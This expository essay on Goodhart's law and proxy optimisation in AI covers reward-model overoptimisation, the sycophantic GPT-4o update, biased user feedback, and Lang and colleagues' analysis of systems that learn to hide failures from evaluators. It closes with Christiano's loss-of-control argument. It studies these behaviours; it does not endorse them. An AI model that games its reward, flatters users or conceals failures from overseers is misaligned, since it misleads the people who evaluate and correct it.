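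A high score can come from real value or from measurement error. An option that scores 1.1 has an error of 0.1 if it is worth 1, and an error of 1.1 if it is worth nothing. Under the power law, the smaller error is about 14,600 times as likely, so the option is almost certainly good. An option that scores 5 has an error of 4 if it is worth 1, and an error of 5 if it is worth nothing. The smaller error is now only 2.4 times as likely, so the score is nearly useless as evidence of value. About one option in 90,000 would score 5 or more, so a developer who compares ten options will probably never find one, but an automatic search through millions will find many.

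El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further selection is useless and strong when it does harm. True values can also have thick tails. If their tail is thicker than that of the errors, most very high scores belong to excellent options, and the measure becomes more reliable as selection gets stricter.

Even when a measure correlates highly with the goal, selecting on it too strongly can cause harm. If the correlation is ρ before any selection, harm can begin once the developer keeps a smaller share of the options than roughly √(1/ρ² − 1). That share is 48% for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% without crossing this threshold would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures apply when the errors are thick-tailed and the goal has an upper limit. In an example where both goal and error followed power laws, harm began only when selection reached about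 one option in four million.

In the cases so far, selection does no worse on average than picking at random, since the expected value in the last column never falls below 0.5. Selection can do worse than that if the errors depend on the true value. Suppose honest assistants get customer ratings close to what they deserve, while manipulative ones get ratings that vary wildly. A shop that picks the top-rated assistant out of thousands will probably pick a manipulative one, even if the ratings of manipulative assistants are no higher on average than they deserve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same small variance at every level of the goal, but have thicker tails where the goal is worse. The expected goal then falls without limit as selection gets stricter.

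In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's own simulation, which is closer to a real product, a recommendation algorithm shows a user 100 items, and the user's taste drifts towards whatever the algorithm has already shown. The researchers tested 100,000 settings of the algorithm on a measure that understated this drift. The measure gave the user's original taste the same weight as 50 past recommendations, when its true weight was only five. Across all the settings, measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The best setting achieved a true satisfaction of 56,539 on the simulation's scale, but the setting with the highest measured satisfaction achieved only 986. The researchers don't present this as strong evidence about real systems, but it shows how a test on fixed records can fail when the system later changes the people it serves.

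*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. In one of its examples, large errors tend to come with low true values, and the expected goal declines faster when the errors have a lighter tail, contrary to what the independent cases suggest. So a developer who knew the tail of the errors would still need to know how errors and true values vary together, and most developers don't know either.

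### Paying for half of a job

Paying people according to a measure puts pressure on it, just as selecting by it does. Economists used to analyse bonuses as a compromise between motivating employees and exposing them to risk, which didn't explain why so many contracts pay a fixed wage. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) developed a model that can explain fixed wages even when the employer has good measures of output and employees respond strongly to bonuses. Their explanation is that most jobs consist of several tasks, and the employer may be able to measure only some of them.

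Imagine that an employee of the online shop spends a hours a day answering chats, which the software counts, and b hours chasing missing refunds, which it doesn't. The shop pays a bonus of w dollars for each hour's worth of chats. In a simplified version of the model, she chooses her hours to make

w × a − [½(a² + b²) + ½ab − 6(a + b)]

as large as possible. The expression in square brackets is the cost of her effort in dollars. The squares mean that each additional hour is more tiring than the last, and ½ab means that time spent on one task makes the other more tiring too. The 6(a + b) is there because she takes some satisfaction in her work and would do a certain amount without a bonus. Her best choice is

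a = 4 + 4w/3 and b = 4 − 2w/3

Without a bonus, she spends four hours each on chats and refunds. With a bonus of $3 an hour for chats, she spends eight hours on chats and two on refunds. She cares about refunds as much as before, but chats now pay more, and the longer day leaves her with less energy for work that earns nothing extra.

Whether the bonus is worthwhile depends on how much the refunds are worth. If an hour of chats brings the shop $3 and an hour of chasing refunds brings it $6, her day's work is worth $36 both without the bonus (12 + 24) and with it (24 + 12), although she now works ten hours instead of eight. If the refunds are worth more than $6 an hour, any bonus for chats reduces the value of her work.

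With p and q as the hourly values of chats and refunds, the bonus that gives the greatest value net of her effort is

w = p − ½q

If she had no other task, the shop should pay her the full $3 that an hour of chats brings in. The ½q is the value lost as the bonus draws her away from refunds. The best bonus falls to $2 when refunds are worth $2 an hour, and to zero when they are worth $6. A weak incentive can therefore be best even though the shop measures chats perfectly and she responds to money. If the tasks didn't compete for her energy, the ½ would become 0 and the best bonus would be $3 whatever refunds were worth.

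The shop could also divide the job, with one person answering chats for a bonus and another handling refunds on a salary. Better measurement of refunds would help too, because the shop could then reward both tasks. The model can also apply where there is no bonus, because a number on a dashboard can change what people attend to.

### An objective that leaves something out

The employee on a fixed wage still spends four hours a day on refunds because she is willing to. A trained model has that willingness only if its training supplied it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses an agent that pursues only its stated objective.

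In the model, a state of the world, s, is a set of L attributes, which are all the quantities a person cares about. Her utility U(s), a number for how good she considers the state, rises with every attribute. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, determines which states are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so once resources are fully in use, nobody can have more of one attribute without having less of another. Each attribute has a lower limit.

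The person can change the world only through a robot, the paper's term for any AI system. She gives it a proxy, an objective that rises with J of the L attributes and ignores the rest. The robot changes the world continuously and eventually raises the proxy to its maximum. Because it reads the J attributes without error, any harm comes from what the proxy leaves out, and measuring the included attributes more accurately would not help.

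Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue (A), the quality of users' engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Her utility is A + B + C + D. Users have limited attention and the page has limited space, so the sum of the squares of the four attributes cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are costly, and well-being is extremely difficult. She chooses A + B as the proxy for her utility. The site starts with high diversity and well-being, and no attribute can fall below zero.

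| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy A + B | Utility A + B + C + D |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 6, 6) | 6 | 18 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the proxy and utility rise together. Because the constraint uses squares, a small cut in diversity from 6 allows revenue to rise from 3 by about twice as much. The trade becomes less favourable as revenue grows, and utility reaches its maximum at (5, 5, 5, 5). Nothing in the proxy shows that utility has peaked. The system continues to trade away diversity and well-being until none is left, and utility ends below its starting level. A designer who judged the system by its first few months would have had good reason to be pleased with it. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has forecast that gaps like the one between revenue and well-being will matter more as AI becomes more capable.

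Theorem 1 in the paper generalises the last row. If the robot's changes settle to a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower limit in that state. If one of them were above its limit, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would improve the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

A state like this need not be bad overall. If the website had started at 2 on every attribute, with a utility of 8, ending at 14.1 would be a large improvement. In this example the damage is also limited, because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero.

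### Losses without a limit

Two attributes are enough to show how utility can fall indefinitely. Let utility be x + y, let the constraint be e^x + e^y ≤ 2, and let the proxy be x alone. Either attribute can now be negative. Utility is highest at x = 0 and y = 0, where it equals 0.

When y is −1, the constraint allows x to reach 0.49, and when y is −5, it allows 0.69. Moving y from −1 to −5 therefore raises the proxy by 0.20 but lowers total utility by 3.80. Going on to y = −10 raises the proxy by only another 0.003, while reducing the person's utility by about 5 more. x always stays below the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, but lowering y always allows a slightly higher x, so a robot that maximises x pushes y down as far as the world permits.

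Theorem 2 gives the condition under which this happens whatever proxy the person chooses. For every level of utility u, the set of possible states that are at least that good must be compact. Here, this means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if, for every u, every incomplete proxy and every attribute the proxy omits, full optimisation drives utility to u or below, provided that the attribute's lower limit is low enough.

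The main step of the proof considers all possible states with utility of at least u. By compactness, one of them, s*, has the highest proxy value. From s*, the robot can lower an omitted attribute a little and raise one that the proxy counts. The new state is possible and has a higher proxy value than s*, so its utility must be below u. A robot that raises the proxy as far as it can eventually exceeds the proxy value of s*, and every state it reaches after that has utility below u. The argument works for any u, so the person can lose any amount of utility.

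To prove the converse, the researchers start from a set that isn't compact. Along some path, an attribute then goes to plus or minus infinity while utility keeps returning to at least u. They construct a proxy that such a path maximises.

The theorem is a statement about full optimisation, and it fails if any of several assumptions does:

- The lower limits may be too high for a disaster. On the website, utility never falls below 14.1.
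- People may be able to exchange attributes at a constant rate. If the constraint were x + y ≤ 2, a state with x = 102 and y = −100 would have the same utility as one with x = 1 and y = 1.
- An omitted attribute may not compete with the others for resources. The robot then gains nothing by reducing it.
- The robot may stop early. At (5, 5, 5, 5), the incomplete proxy has produced the best state there is.

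How far the theorem applies to a real product is therefore an empirical question. The exception for constant exchange seems unlikely to cover most human goods, since few people would accept endless losses of sleep in return for income. The lower limits and the degree of optimisation are harder to judge. A shop assistant that ignores customers' well-being can do only limited damage in a chat about refunds, and the theorem does not specify when, or at what level of capability, the losses begin.

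### Updating the objective in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. For both, they also assume that utility has diminishing returns and that the constraint is convex, like the website's sum of squares.

One remedy is to make the robot leave the omitted attributes as they are. If diversity and well-being each stay at 6, the squares of revenue and quality can add up to 28. Optimising the proxy then brings revenue and quality to about 3.74 each and utility to 19.5, close to the maximum of 20. With everything else fixed, any gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. But the robot has to avoid affecting many attributes that nobody has listed for it. Researchers have tried penalising any large change to the world instead, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult to do reliably.

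The other remedy is to update the proxy at regular intervals. This can fail with a wasteful robot, which might destroy a vast amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before the first update. The only safe instruction would then be to switch it off immediately. The researchers therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces an omitted attribute only when this frees resources to increase the proxy.

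The designer then needs to know which attributes to include. For this the researchers define the sensitivity of an attribute as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

or how much utility a small additional amount of the attribute brings for the resources it uses. On the website this is 1/(2sᵢ). In the starting state, the sensitivity is 1/6 for revenue and quality and 1/12 for diversity and well-being, so A + B was the right proxy to begin with. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are 1/10, and the designer should stop the system. If she checks late and finds it at (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74), she should change the proxy to C + D.

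Theorem 3 guarantees that a proxy made of the most sensitive attributes increases utility, but only within some neighbourhood of the current state, so the designer has to check the robot before it can leave that neighbourhood. If the guarantee holds within one unit and the robot moves at most a tenth of a unit per day, the designer has to check at least every ten days. A robot that is twice as fast requires checks twice as often. When the two remedies are combined, so that the proxy at each check contains only the most and the least sensitive attributes and the robot holds all the others constant, the process converges to the best possible state.

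The proofs assume that the person sees the whole state at each check, including the well-being that was too hard to measure. Updating the proxy can't replace measuring the omitted outcomes, but it does reduce how much measurement the designer needs. A system that learns from every click requires a continuous stream of data, while an occasional survey might be enough to show that well-being has become the most sensitive attribute. The robot also mustn't interfere with the checks or with the designer's ability to change its objective.

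### Reward models

Developers of language models often optimise a proxy that is itself a model. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly on the reward model. The reward model only approximates people's preferences, so the language model can learn to give answers that score highly because of the reward model's mistakes.

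Having people judge answers at every stage of training is expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in their place. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements, optimised answers against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

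One method they tried was to generate many answers and keep the one that the proxy rated highest. The improvement in the gold score then followed

d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's original ones, and α and β are constants for a given proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at d = α/β the entire improvement is gone. Before running the experiment, a developer doesn't know α or β, so she doesn't know where the peak is.

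The paper also considers how the four mechanisms might appear in language models. If informative answers tend to be longer, for instance, a reward model may learn to favour length. Optimising against that reward model then produces longer answers that are no better.

These experiments are four years old, and the researchers cautioned against extrapolating from them. The models weren't capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy, but the researchers thought it plausible that later models would be, and that the formulas might then no longer hold. The gold model was also a stand-in for human judgement, so the results show how one model's approximation of another fails, and human judgement may differ from both.

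In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider what happens as systems become more capable. They observe that most reported cases of systems exploiting their objectives have been harmless, and that developers could usually correct the objective. They ask when this would stop being true, and compare two uninformed approaches. A robot with an untrained network falls over, which is useless but does little damage, whereas an extremely capable robot that pursues an arbitrary objective might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

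Marklund and colleagues prove that if the capable robot's result is typically far worse, then virtually any fixed objective that judges only outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, unless the objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. For example, a utility company might reward a coding agent for fewer power cuts and for passing simulation tests. An agent that acted at random would struggle to get a single change accepted into the software that runs the grid, so the danger comes from the agent's competence. The researchers also show that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces something valuable. Their result does not cover objectives that judge actions directly, as when a developer trains a system to imitate people. It also assumes an agent that finds the best possible plan for its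 objective, which no existing system does in an environment as complicated as the real world.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that training never fully achieves even a perfectly specified objective, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and the search for the best model stops early. Developers also can't specify human preferences perfectly. Since nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation becomes harmful, Maier and colleagues argue for a limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI.

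The premises are sound, but they don't establish the conclusion. Every measure has errors, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that some errors are harmless however strong the selection. Maier and colleagues treat harmful errors as the plausible default, but give no evidence about how errors are distributed in actual systems. Imperfect training can also weaken the case for the conclusion, because a model that falls short of its objective has not carried out the full optimisation that Theorem 2 requires.

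In the 2022 experiments, the researchers could see the decline because they had the gold score, a separate measure of the outcome. A developer without such a measure would have seen only the proxy score, which was still rising.

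## What do AI systems learn from the feedback people happen to give?

Developers who can't measure an outcome directly often use people's reactions instead. They can log what users do, collect ratings some users volunteer, or pay annotators to compare answers. A reward model trained on any of these learns what particular people thought at a particular moment, based on what they could see.

### Clicks, thumbs and paid comparisons

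Behaviour is the most plentiful kind of feedback because software can log every click and every minute of watching without asking anyone. Most of this data comes from heavy users, and none comes from people who have given up on the product. People click on a headline before they read the article, so a click shows what they expected from it, and the headline's place on the page also affects whether they click (position bias). Watch time is recorded during the experience itself, but recording stops when the viewer closes the page, so it can't include any later regret.

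*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that implicit feedback contains no definite negatives. A user who doesn't react to an answer may have disliked it or had nothing to add. Developers can record behaviour in finer detail, and *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) describes a reward model that uses mouse and eye movements. The model needs those movements as input, so developers have to show people every new round of answers before it can score them.

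A thumbs-up is a deliberate judgement, but like the online shop's 500 ratings, it comes only from users who choose to give one. These users have read the answer but often can't tell whether it is right. If the assistant searched the web, they probably haven't seen the pages it found. They also tend to rate the answer before acting on it. For example, a customer may give a thumbs-up to "your refund will arrive in ten days" before finding out whether the refund arrives on time.

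Developers who pay for comparisons choose which answers get judged, so it matters less that some users give no feedback. But the person who had the original problem isn't the one judging the answers. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with annotators' preferences as the main reward. The annotators saw a description of the character, the conversation so far and the latest replies, and ranked the replies by how engaging they were. Some read other people's conversations and others chatted with the character themselves, but all judged each reply immediately.

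Single annotators' choices were also noisy. In one experiment, three annotators judged every pair of replies. Before training on these judgements, a reward model matched the choice of one randomly chosen annotator on 59% of pairs, and training raised this only to about 60%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised the match rate from 67% to 71%. A developer who tested against single annotators would have concluded that the training had barely helped.

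### Engagement and stated preferences on Twitter

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a ranking built on users' behaviour gives them more of what they say they want, as it should if behaviour shows what people want. The study looked at Twitter, now called X, whose default ranking predicted whether a user would engage with a tweet in any of ten ways, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on it for at least two minutes.

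In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 Americans who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each participant, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that the participant followed. Each person then answered questions about both sets, mixed in random order. Unlike many earlier studies, this design separates the effect of the ranking from people's choices about whom to follow. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis before they started.

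The engagement-ranked tweets were more partisan than the recent ones and more hostile to the opposing political side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. This is a modest difference. If partisanship followed a bell curve, a random engagement-ranked tweet would be more partisan than a random recent one about 57% of the time. The effect on anger was larger, at 0.47 standard deviations for all tweets and 0.75 for political ones. The ranked tweets also left readers feeling worse about the other side (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08).

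For each tweet, the researchers asked participants whether they wanted to see others like it. Participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets to the recent ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they preferred the recent political tweets to the ranked ones, by 0.18. Twitter's experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. A team that measured only time spent would not have learned that users preferred the recent political tweets.

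A platform that ranked posts by what people say they want to see might show them fewer opposing views. Milli and colleagues built a third timeline from the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see, out of about twenty in the survey. This timeline was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement ranking. But nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

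Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced hostile content without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. But a designer has to decide that hostility is bad, so the rule no longer relies on users' preferences alone. The results might also change if there were more tweets to choose from, since the engagement ranking had selected about half of the twenty. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study covered only one point in time. Milli and colleagues point out that an experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which ran for up to three months, found no significant effect of ranking on how users felt about the two sides in general.

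### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbot developers had a similar problem with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model and withdrew it within days because the model had become too sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them when they needed correction. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also fuelled users' anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

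OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company said the signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The other changes involved the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much of the increase in sycophancy came from the ratings.

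Before the update's release, its results on OpenAI's standard evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. So did the results of an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model while the company tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The thumbs ratings were a poor check because OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-ups. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

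Some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they had no score to support this impression and were more worried about the model's tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the positive numbers and chose to launch, which it later described as the wrong call.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

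OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and give hands-on testing more weight. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour or personality problems, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. For some releases, it planned a trial with users who volunteer to give feedback. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Data on long-term satisfaction is harder to collect than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings because someone has to ask users for it later.

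### Why thumbs reward the wrong replies

Meta's researchers found several reasons why ratings misled their models. Users often gave a thumbs-up to a concrete answer but not to the clarifying question that came before it. A model trained to predict a thumbs-up therefore scored a long answer higher than a useful question. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common, so the model learned to score those highly too.

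The share of positive ratings also differed widely between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images. A model could predict ratings well by recognising the kind of conversation, regardless of the reply's quality, and could also use signs of satisfaction from several messages earlier. Nie and colleagues decided against using these ratings directly as a reward. They used them, along with a prediction of whether the user would write again within ten minutes, to help choose which generated replies to include in the training data.

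Unlike most developers, the team could test each new version on live users. A reward model built on user conversations scored the twelfth version higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time, while one built on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, people used the characters about as often as before, but the amount of use among active users fell by 2.9%. The researchers treated this as over-optimisation of the reward model and afterwards aimed to keep such win rates below 65%.

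Seven of the eight versions that Meta tested after the public launch increased engagement. Meta describes the characters as a source of entertainment, social connection and well-being, but the live tests measured how much people used them, so the results can't show whether users were better off.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a language model to classify over 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude assistant from late 2024 to late 2025. They looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed moral judgements or personal decisions over to the AI. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

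In some conversations, users seemed to have already been harmed. Where they had acted on the AI's advice against their own values, for example by sending a message it had written and then regretting it, approval was well below average. Where they had come to believe something false, approval was above average, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Thumbs ratings therefore reflected harm when users noticed it in time to rate the conversation. A user who regrets sending a message a week later may never return to change her rating.

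Sharma and colleagues caution that each rating applies to a whole conversation and that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. The people who give ratings may also change. The share of worrying conversations among those rated rose over the year, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude's conversations overall had become more worrying. Fewer people may have complained about basic mistakes as the model made fewer of them, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those rated. In a separate random sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs.

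### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

The simplest explanation for sycophancy is that people like agreement and models learn this preference from them. Recent evidence suggests that the preference depends heavily on whom developers ask. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human comparisons, using a language model to score how far each answer agreed with the user. In a check on 299 examples, the model's labels for whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time.

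Each margin in the table is the percentage of comparisons where people chose the more agreeable answer minus the percentage where they chose the less agreeable one. The last column covers only cases where the user had made a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim.

| Collection | Who judged | Margin, all claims | Margin, mistaken moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, answering as if they had written the request | +10.6 | +3.4 |
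| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site for comparing models | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets, and much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. But Chatbot Arena's users clearly favoured agreement with mistaken moral claims, while the annotators in five countries slightly favoured disagreement. High stakes roughly doubled the margin in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena, from 7.8 to 16.3, but cut it from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference reflects the choice of people, examples and instructions as well as the answers themselves.

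Even a weak preference for agreement can matter once a developer trains on it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the highest-reward answers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training against a reward model.

Suppose a user makes a false claim and 20% of a model's possible answers agree with it. Suppose also that people prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one only 55% of the time, and that the rewards for each kind follow bell curves of equal width. If the developer keeps the 1% of answers with the highest rewards, the share that agree with the false claim rises from 20% to about 29%. So although the weak margins Bhattacharjee and colleagues found are good evidence that people don't have a strong general taste for flattery, they don't show how sycophantic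 a model will be after training.

### Rating what the record shows

People who know exactly what they want can also give misleading feedback when they can't see everything that happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what training does in this case. Its theory assumes an evaluator who has a fixed and correct sense of what is good but sees only a record of what the AI system did.

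Call a complete course of events a history, s, and let G(s) be its true value to the evaluator. The history leaves a record o. From the record she forms a belief B(s′ | o), which is the probability that she gives to each history s′ that might have produced it. Her rating is the average value of those histories:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

When she compares two histories, she more often chooses the one with the higher rating, and her choices are more consistent when the difference is larger. With enough comparisons, training recovers G_obs up to a constant. The policy that scores best in training is therefore the one with the highest average G_obs, meaning the one whose behaviour looks best to her.

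Suppose a failure is worth −5. If the record shows the failure, the person giving feedback rates it −5. If the record is uninformative, she thinks it equally likely that the system failed and that nothing happened, which is worth 0, so she rates the history −2.5. Under a standard choice formula, she would prefer the unseen failure to the visible one in about 92% of comparisons. The system therefore learns to favour the unseen failure, although both are equally bad. The gap would narrow if she were more suspicious, but it would close only if she were certain that every uninformative record meant a failure.

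Lang and colleagues measure her mistakes in both directions:

- overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
- underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

The unseen failure has an overestimation error of 2.5. If nothing had happened, the same record would have an underestimation error of 2.5. Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) are the average overestimation and underestimation errors over everything a policy π does. J(π) is the policy's average true value, and J_obs(π) is its average rating.

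A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if its Ē⁺ and J_obs are both higher. Suppose a system can do a job by two methods. A success is worth 5 and always shows in the record. Method A fails on 20% of jobs, and its failures also show in the record. Method B fails on 25% of jobs, and the record is uninformative when it fails.

| Method | True average value | Average rating |
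|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 | 3 |
| B | 0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 5 = 2.5 | 0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 2.5 = 3.125 |

Training picks method B, although B fails more often. A policy is "deceptive" in this sense if it regularly gives the evaluator false beliefs and training favours it for the ratings those beliefs produce, whether or not the system intends anything.

In overjustification, the system corrects an evaluator's unfairly low impression of its work (lowering Ē⁻) in a way that leaves her worse off (lowering J). Suppose the system always succeeds at a job, but its record is uninformative and the evaluator thinks success and no attempt are equally likely. She rates a success worth 5 at 2.5. A long report would prove that the job was done but waste time worth 1, so she would rate the success with the report at its true value of 4. Because that rating is higher, training teaches the system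 to add the report. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting on last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next week's.

Theorem 4.5 covers the case where each history leads to exactly one record. If a trained policy has the highest possible rating but not the highest true value, and another policy has the highest possible true value but not the highest rating, then the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both compared with the other policy.

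The reason follows from the definitions. For any policy,

J_obs = J + Ē⁺ − Ē⁻

The trained policy has a higher J_obs but a lower J than the truly best policy, so its Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ must be higher, which means either its Ē⁺ is higher or its Ē⁻ is lower. A higher Ē⁺ together with the higher J_obs is called deceptive inflation, and a lower Ē⁻ together with the lower J is called overjustification.

The theorem doesn't quantify the loss, and it doesn't apply when the same policy is best by both measures, as it may be if the records are good. It also assumes unlimited comparisons and an evaluator who makes only random mistakes given her beliefs. Real evaluators are less rational than that, but Lang and colleagues expect the problem to be at least as bad with them.

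An evaluator who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would not be misled on average, because she would know that method B's uninformative records always mean failure and would rate them −5. In practice, evaluators rarely know this much about a system that is still in training.

### Allowing for what the evaluator couldn't see

Part of the error arises because the training software treats −2.5 as the value of the unseen failure, when it is an average of two possibilities. If developers know what the evaluator believes when she sees each record, the software can work backwards from her choices.

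Let n be the value of nothing happening and f the value of a failure. Her choices show that she rates the uninformative record 2.5 higher than a visible failure:

(n + f)/2 − f = 2.5

This gives n − f = 5. The software can now infer that a failure is 5 worse than doing nothing, whether or not the record shows the failure, and training no longer favours unseen failures.

The calculation worked because seen and unseen failures had the same value. But an unseen failure might be worse, for instance because nobody repairs the damage. If its value is u and f stays at −5, the evaluator's choices show only that n + u = −5. The true values might be n = 0 and u = −5, but n = −10 and u = 5 fit just as well, which would make an unseen failure better than doing nothing. More comparisons of the same records don't help, because she would make the same choices in both cases. A record that plainly showed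 that nothing had happened would reveal n, and therefore u.

Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the ambiguity, and write it as

ker B ∩ im Γ

Here ker B contains every change to the histories' values that leaves all the evaluator's ratings unchanged, such as adding 10 to u and subtracting 10 from n. The set im Γ contains the changes that could arise from giving each state of the world a value and adding these up over time. By Theorem 5.2, her choices determine the true values, up to a constant, exactly when the only change in both sets is zero. The constant doesn't matter, because adding the same amount to every history's value doesn't change the best policy.

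The researchers tried this correction in four small simulations with an artificial evaluator. Ordinary training chose the wrong policy in all four, while training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs chose the best one in three. In one of those three, the theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain, and the researchers attributed the success to luck. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the model of the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. When ambiguity remains, a policy that fits all the evaluator's choices can be worse than the one ordinary training would have produced.

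To use the method on a real assistant, developers would need to know what each evaluator would believe on seeing each possible record, and these beliefs differ from person to person. People also don't hold beliefs about every detail of a complicated system, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only their expectations about the features that matter to them. Developers could also let the evaluator question the system about what happened, if they had a way to get reliable answers. Another option is to combine many judgements based on partial records, which are easier to collect, with a smaller number based on everything that happened.

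## Does more capable AI widen the gap between what is easy and what is hard to measure?

People may need days to judge a long piece of work by an AI system, but a computer can check in seconds whether code passes a test. Developers can therefore train and test their systems far more often on work that software can score. AI systems might then improve quickly at such work and slowly at everything else, widening the gap with each new generation. Paul Christiano based the first part of his 2019 essay "What failure looks like" on this concern, and argued that people could gradually lose control of the future as a result.

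### Christiano's argument

The argument assumes that developers haven't solved intent alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. It has three premises.

Trial and error works on any goal that someone can measure quickly and easily. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It can't use the same method to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Helping him requires understanding what he wants and how politics works.

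The second premise is that machine learning improves trial and error faster than it improves this kind of understanding. Software can try far more messages than a campaign team could, or it can predict how voters will react and search for the message with the best predicted response.

The third premise is that institutions then drift towards whatever they can measure. A police force under pressure to reduce reported crime can prevent crimes or discourage victims from reporting them, and a more powerful search will find more ways to discourage reporting. For a while, people notice such tricks and correct the measure. Christiano expects the corrections to eventually become too complicated for people, who will hand them to AI systems that again pursue something measurable. People might grow richer throughout while losing influence over where society is heading.

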